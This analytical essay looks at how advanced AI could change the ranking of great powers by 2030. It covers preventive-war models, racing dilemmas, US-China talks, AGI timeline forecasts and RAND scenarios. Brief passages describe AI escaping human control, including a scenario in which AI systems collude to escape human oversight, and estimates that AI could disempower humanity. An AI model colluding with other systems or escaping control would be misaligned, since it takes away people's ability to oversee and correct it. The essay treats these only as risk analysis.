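Fearon's model can be used to calculate how likely a declining state must think its rival's breakthrough is before attacking becomes the better choice. Suppose a breakthrough would raise the rival's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.95. If the cost of war is 2, the declining state does better by attacking once it thinks a breakthrough is more than about 26% likely, so it may start a war over something it considers improbable. If the cost is 50, it wouldn't attack even if it were certain of a breakthrough.

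Rendall and his colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That disbelief would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also leave governments less prepared for AI that escapes control.

Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack into three strategies: protecting or hiding AI facilities, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring rivals with openness or shared technology. Protection conflicts with MAIM, which relies on everyone's projects staying vulnerable. A well-hidden project is harder to attack, but rivals who suspect it exists may imagine the worst. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Reassurance avoids both problems, but it requires the leading state to give up some secrecy or some of its advantage.

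### Whether a faster race is safer

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether speed makes war more or less likely. Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the long period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI capabilities are harder to assess than missiles, which governments can count.

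She therefore argues that a faster race could be safer, because it would shorten the period of uncertainty, if rivals could follow one another's progress through test results and the amount of computing power in use. AGI might then help leaders avoid mistakes, for example by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade or what damage sanctions would cause. Governments and companies could keep their own systems but agree on common tests and assumptions, so that their forecasts became more alike.

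Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the speed of the race is itself the problem. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. Companies once held some models back for many months before release, but external testing now often lasts days or weeks. He fears that armed forces will face similar pressure. In a "flash war", automated systems on both sides would respond to each other so fast that people couldn't stop the fighting before it did great harm. Something similar happened to the stock market in the "flash crash" of 2010.

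Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timelines. Writing in 2025, Kreps expected AGI in 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He also thought AI would probably surpass people in almost all aspects of coding by the end of 2025, which was too optimistic, since models in 2026 still often failed at complex debugging. Kreps's case for shortening the wait is stronger if AGI is decades away, because speeding up would save little time if it is only a year or two away and would leave even less time for diplomacy.

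Kreps and Brundage also worry about different causes of war. Kreps wants to reduce the misjudgements that Fearon described. Better information would help a government that overestimated the chance of a breakthrough, but it wouldn't solve the commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides are fully informed. Faster change makes that problem worse because more power shifts before the states can make a new deal.

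The best part of Kreps's argument is therefore her case for openness, which doesn't require a faster race. She accepts that openness creates its own dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that hides it. Fierce competition makes it harder to choose openness, which supports Brundage's argument.

### Racing and restraint

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. A government would race because it expected the winner to gain a decisive military advantage. But that same expectation gives the side that is losing a reason to attack, encourages both sides to take shortcuts on safety, and makes the winning system a tempting tool for seizing power at home. They conclude that the countries face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

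Others see the race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. RAND's Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon use the term in the title of their study of the race to AGI. Trust is enough to end a trust dilemma, but ending a prisoner's dilemma also requires some way to punish cheating.

Which of the two applies depends partly on how dangerous racing is. Suppose sharing the benefits of AI is worth 5 to each country, a monopoly is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and losing control of AI is worth -20 to each. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The table shows the average result for one country.

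| What the countries do | Lower danger: 10% chance of losing control if one races, 20% if both do | Higher danger: 20% if one races, 30% if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 5 | 5 |
| It races alone | 7 | 4 |
| Both race | 0 | −2.5 |
| Only its rival races | −2 | −4 |

In the lower-danger column, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The higher-danger column shows a trust dilemma, in which racing is better only if the rival races. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the chance of losing control in a one-sided race passes one in six.

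Governments could disagree about that chance by a factor of thousands. Hendrycks and his colleagues write that when physicists feared the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A government with that standard would refuse to race in either column. But Hendrycks and his colleagues fear that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more to avoid losing to a rival, just as some people in the Cold War preferred nuclear war to Communist rule.

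Inspections can make restraint worthwhile even in the lower-danger column. If a country caught cheating finds itself in a race with its rival, its gain falls from 7 to 0. Cheating then yields less on average than restraint once the chance of being caught exceeds 29%. An inspection system could therefore miss most violations and still discourage them. A credible threat of sabotage could have the same effect, but at a greater risk of war.

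Brundage points out that large data centres full of chips are easy to see, so inspectors could count them. But knowing where chips are doesn't reveal who controls them or what they are used for, and one country may run a data centre in another. Rendall and his colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, which would make limits on chips much less useful.

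Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI because its military and civilian uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies that joined could sell to governments willing to pay more, while those that stayed out might lose access to important markets. This could help governments distinguish military systems from civilian ones, but it wouldn't stop a country from using civilian AI to speed up military research.

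China may not be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and his colleagues see little public sign that it is, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a contest is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that Washington's looser controls on chip exports don't fit a determined race either. China could be hiding its intentions, so its public behaviour is weak evidence. But if it isn't racing and the two countries are in a trust dilemma, American racing could provoke China into racing too.

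### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. They already had one agreement to build on, from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Neither country sacrificed much by agreeing to this, because neither wanted to give up control of its own arsenal.

Brundage suggests other areas where their interests overlap. Both countries would suffer if either lost control of its AI, if terrorists stole an advanced model, or if widely available AI helped people make biological weapons. The two governments could warn each other before major model releases, arrange visits to research centres and study AI safety together. He also wants them to prepare for fast-moving crises before one occurs, unlike Washington and Moscow, which set up their hotline only after the Cuban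 missile crisis had shown they needed one.

Rendall and his colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail. Such research would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. But it might also make a race look safer, and so more attractive, to a government that cares mainly about winning.

Warnings and hotlines can prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding. They do much less to reassure a country that correctly expects to be at its rival's mercy within a year, because the rival could then ignore any promise it had made. An agreement to slow the shift in power would address that fear more directly. In the example based on Fearon's model, spreading the shift over six years prevented a war that a one-year shift would have caused. Each side would still have to check that the other was keeping to the agreed pace.

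## How soon the ranking could change

A shift in power before the end of 2030, the "near term" here, would leave governments little time to build new forces, find allies and strike deals, as they could if the shift took decades. Forecasters often treat the arrival of AGI or ASI, its effect on what economies produce or armed forces can do, and the resulting change in the ranking of countries as if they shared one date, but they can happen far apart. For example, the United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan within a month, but a year later it had only about nine.

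### When AGI might exist

Forecasts of AGI differ partly because forecasters define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses one of the strictest definitions. To qualify as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

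The 2050 date leaves out the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, the experts' forecast gives AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020 their median was about 50 years away. Their definition requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car, among other things, but not to beat the best professionals in every office job.

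The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an earlier milestone called the *automated coder*. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median date as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030, both about a year and a half earlier than their forecasts three months before. According to *a visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026), both had moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025.

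A later update from the AI Futures Project explains a simple way to estimate the date. If AI makes a company's programmers u times as fast, and u − 1 doubles at a steady rate until u reaches 20, then

months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates, a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months, give 21 months and a date in 2028. With the same doubling time, a present speed-up of 1.04, roughly his lower bound, gives 44 months, and one of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, gives 13 months. The date therefore varies by about two and a half years depending on the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well.

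| Forecaster | What must exist | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | – | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | – | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | General AI that passes a set of tests | 2029 | 2033 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than top professionals in all office work | 2039, if before 2100 | 2050, if before 2100 |

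The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, so its forecasts leave out treaties, new laws and pauses like OpenAI's in September 2026. An automated coder would not yet be AGI, let alone superintelligence, though it might speed up the research that leads to both.

### Experts have been too slow

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

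The institute's 2026 survey was partly out of date before it closed. Experts forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year, on METR's measure, with a success rate of 80%. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

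The median expert also gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do eight-hour tasks by 2030. If task length doubles every four months, it will grow from three hours to eight in less than six months. For the 2030 date to be right, each doubling would have to take about three years.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he now thinks he underestimated the pace too.

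This record is a good reason to discount the 2050 median somewhat, but it doesn't show by how much. Most of the errors concern tests that AI companies can practise for, while the institute's definition covers every kind of office work, including tasks nobody has written a test for. Some forecasts have also been much too early. According to TechBullion, Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026.

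The experts who expect AGI in 2050 still gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity, including a 35% chance that it would be at least comparable to agriculture. A country's strength could therefore change considerably before any system meets the institute's definition of AGI.

### How long it takes to build things

AGI could exist as soon as a company finished training it, but new factories and weapons would take much longer to build. The table shows how long some large projects have taken, and when similar ones would finish if they began in January 2027. The power figure, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is the time taken to connect new power stations to the American grid.

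| Project | Past example | Finished if begun in January 2027 | What AI could shorten | What else takes time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | 3.5 years for TSMC's first Arizona factory, from construction to volume production | Mid-2030 | Design, and finding faults in production | Construction and delivery of machines |
| Power connection | Nearly 5 years for a typical project completed in 2023, from request to operation | Late 2031 | Studies of the effect on the grid | Permits, transformers and new lines |
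| Satellite constellation | About 8 years for Starlink, from announcement to some 4,000 satellites | 2035 | Satellite design and control software | Production, launches and radio licences |
| Combat aircraft | Almost 14 years for the F-35, from development contract to first squadron ready for combat | Late 2040 | Software and simulated tests | Flight tests, budgets and training |
| Missile submarine | 17 to 18 years for the Columbia class, from formal development to expected delivery of the first boat | 2044 or 2045 | Design and production planning | Shipyard space, skilled workers and sea trials |

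The chip factory is the only one of these five that would be ready before the end of 2030, and its chips would still have to go into data centres. If ASI arrived at the end of 2028, a country would have two years to use it before the near term ended. Every project in the table took longer than that.

AI would shorten design more than construction. The Columbia programme spent about ten years on development before starting construction of the first boat, which should take another eight. If AI made development ten times faster and left construction unchanged, the first boat of a similar class would still not be ready until about the start of 2036.

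A government in a hurry can move much faster than in these examples. The US Navy began work on the Polaris missile submarine in late 1956 and sent the first one on patrol in November 1960. To save time, it cut open the hull of an attack submarine already under construction and inserted a section for missiles. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. Political urgency might shorten projects as much as AI does, but democracies seldom act with such urgency in peacetime.

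Software avoids most of these delays. A better model could find flaws in an enemy's networks, search satellite pictures that analysts already have, or control drones already in storage. Any change in the ranking before 2030 would probably come from cyberattacks or better use of existing weapons, since new ships and factories would arrive too late.

### What a new ranking by 2030 would require

Growth alone is very unlikely to change the order of the two largest economies by 2030. At market exchange rates, China would have to grow almost 11 percentage points a year faster than the United States from 2026 to catch up. At purchasing power parity, China is already ahead, and the United States, which now grows about two points a year slower than China, would have to grow nearly eight points faster to catch up.

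Forecasters expect far less than that. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter article, summarises a survey in which Ezra Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. In the survey's scenario of moderate progress by 2030, respondents expected AI to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Even in its scenario of rapid progress, most groups' central forecasts were for growth of no more than 4% a year. The newsletter's writer suspects that the AI specialists, who were more optimistic, were partly promoting their own industry.

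Some of the delay would come from adoption. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. It then gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within three years of that point, and a 50% chance within ten years. It compares AI to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for them.

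If the two delays are independent, these odds imply only about an 8% chance that AI does half of all knowledge work by the end of 2030. But an intelligence explosion that brought AGI early might also produce systems that were very good at helping companies adopt AGI. Short delays would then be more likely to occur together, and the chance would be higher than 8%.

### When multiplying the odds misleads

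The same problem affects estimates of whether one country could use AI to dominate the others. Suppose five things have to happen by 2030:

1. Someone builds superintelligence.
2. The country that has it stays ahead of rivals who copy or steal.
3. Its government and armed forces put the system to use quickly.
4. They find a way around the rivals' nuclear weapons.
5. They keep control of the AI while rivals try to stop them.

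If each of the five steps has an independent 50% chance, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At 80% each, it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A person could therefore think each step is more likely than not and still be right to doubt that all five will happen.

However, the steps are not independent, because superintelligence might make several of the others easier. Suppose it has a 50% chance of arriving, and each of the other four conditions has a 90% chance of holding if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Taken alone, every condition still has a 50% chance. But the chance of all five is now

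0.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 33%

This is over ten times the result of multiplying five separate 50% chances. The correct method is to multiply the chance of each condition given that the earlier ones hold.

The size of the correction depends on how much superintelligence would help. Fearon doubts that it could defeat nuclear deterrence, and it might make keeping control harder. If the chance of keeping control were 50% even with superintelligence, the result would fall from 33% to 18%. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, and each of the other conditions had a 90% chance once it did, the result would be under 7%. The list also covers only one route. Cheap autonomous weapons could change the military ranking without superintelligence, and that possibility would have to be counted separately.

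*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a LessWrong post, predicts a major upset. It gives superintelligence about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. If superintelligence arrives, the post puts the chance that the leading project tries to make one country dominant at two thirds, and the chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe at a quarter. Together, these estimates imply a one-in-six chance of successful domination if superintelligence arrives, or about 8% by the end of 2031 after accounting for the 50% chance of arrival.

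The post puts the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity much higher, at 58% overall and roughly 29% by the end of 2031. These are personal judgements with little evidence behind them, but they show that someone can expect advanced AI to overturn the world order soon and still think lasting dominance by one country is unlikely.

### RAND's eight futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND study by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), presents scenarios for what the world might look like after AGI, depending on who benefits and whether one developer or several lead. It gives no dates or probabilities. The researchers drafted the scenarios after reviewing the literature, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and then revised them.

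| Result | Several developers | One developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: the allies adopt AGI quickly and deny rivals chips | *The New ’90s*: the US government controls development, and rivals are over a year behind |
| Its rivals gain | *Cold War 2*: China matches the United States, which loses its economic and military edge | *Authoritarian Advantage*: China uses AGI more effectively while America struggles with unemployment and unrest |
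| Both lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and small states use it | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems work together and escape human control |
| Development stops | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers secretly evade | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China risks war to avoid permanent decline |

*The New ’90s* and *Authoritarian Advantage* differ mainly in which society copes better with AGI. In *The New ’90s*, the United States gains from rapid research in materials, biology and manufacturing, while its rivals are years behind in using AGI. In *Authoritarian Advantage*, AGI helps China by strengthening surveillance and giving its rulers honest advice that frightened subordinates would withhold. This scenario assumes that the AI is loyal and truthful, which *The AGI Coup* shows nobody can take for granted.

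The cause is different in *The Wild Frontier*. If AGI is cheap to build or easy to steal, export controls fail and governments face many newly powerful opponents at once. Pavel and colleagues think the number of developers may influence the outcome most, and that chip controls could affect that number. They admit it's unclear whether leading in AI would bring a geopolitical advantage, since a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits.

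The researchers chose the study's scenarios for their impact, not their probability, and focused on effects that are "perhaps unlikely but significant". They also assumed that AGI is possible and transformative. The study is therefore useful for preparing for different outcomes but can't show how likely any of them is. Most of the interviewees were AI experts, so the researchers may have underrated obstacles outside the technology.

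Expert interviews can also become outdated quickly. The experts consulted for *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, the 2023 RAND paper that preceded the study, thought China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. DeepSeek's inventions have since cast some doubt on that view.

### Segal's conditional answer

According to Segal, AI's effect on geopolitics depends on how the technology develops. The company leaders he cites expect superintelligence near or just after the end of the decade. But if progress requires new types of model and further breakthroughs, or meets unexpected bottlenecks, nobody can estimate the date well.

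The path also affects whether governments or companies hold the power. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal thinks companies that achieved superintelligence might be able to launch cyberattacks or even seize power, so he wants American strategy to allow for uncertainty about how power will be divided between governments and companies.

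He points to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk while its Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. Such a dispute could delay the military benefit of a breakthrough by months, which may be as long as the lead itself.

### Who expects an upset

Few analysts have given a probability that AI will reorder the great powers by 2030, and none of the surveys described here included that question. Analysts' views on timing must therefore be inferred mostly from what they say about related questions.

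| Analyst | What they argue | What it implies for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Beckley | No country is rising fast enough to overturn the present balance | Upset unlikely |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI will transform the economy over decades | Upset through economic growth unlikely |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | Nuclear deterrence will probably hold, unless AI advances extremely fast | Domination of nuclear powers unlikely |
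| Pavel and colleagues | The largest effects are "perhaps unlikely but significant" | Upset perhaps unlikely, with no date given |
| Segal | Superintelligence would transform geopolitics but may not arrive | Depends on the technology |
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence could arrive by about 2030, and a short lead could be decisive | Upset likely |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Even odds of superintelligence by the end of 2031, with major change around the same time | Upset close to an even chance |

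It is fair to say that "many analysts" think a near-term upset unlikely if that means several well-known scholars have given reasons to doubt one. Their reasons are fairly independent. If Beckley's population figures were wrong, for example, the argument from nuclear deterrence would be unaffected. But the evidence doesn't show that most analysts hold this view. Economists who forecast slow growth haven't ruled out an upset caused by a cyber weapon, nor have deterrence specialists ruled out a change in economic ranking.

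There is less support for the opposite claim, that many analysts expect the ranking to change before 2030. The clearest examples are people who work on AI or write about its risks, and much of their case relies on the shared assumption of an early intelligence explosion. They know the technology well, and recent progress has supported those who expected it to be fast, but this is evidence about predictions of AI capabilities, not of their effect on the balance of power.

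Many reports that urge governments to prepare belong to neither camp. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, says governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or ASI within five years, and Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, want a European preparedness report within about six months because AGI "may be near". Governments can prepare for an event without thinking it likely, as they do when they build flood defences against a once-a-century storm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and this advice would be worthwhile whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050.
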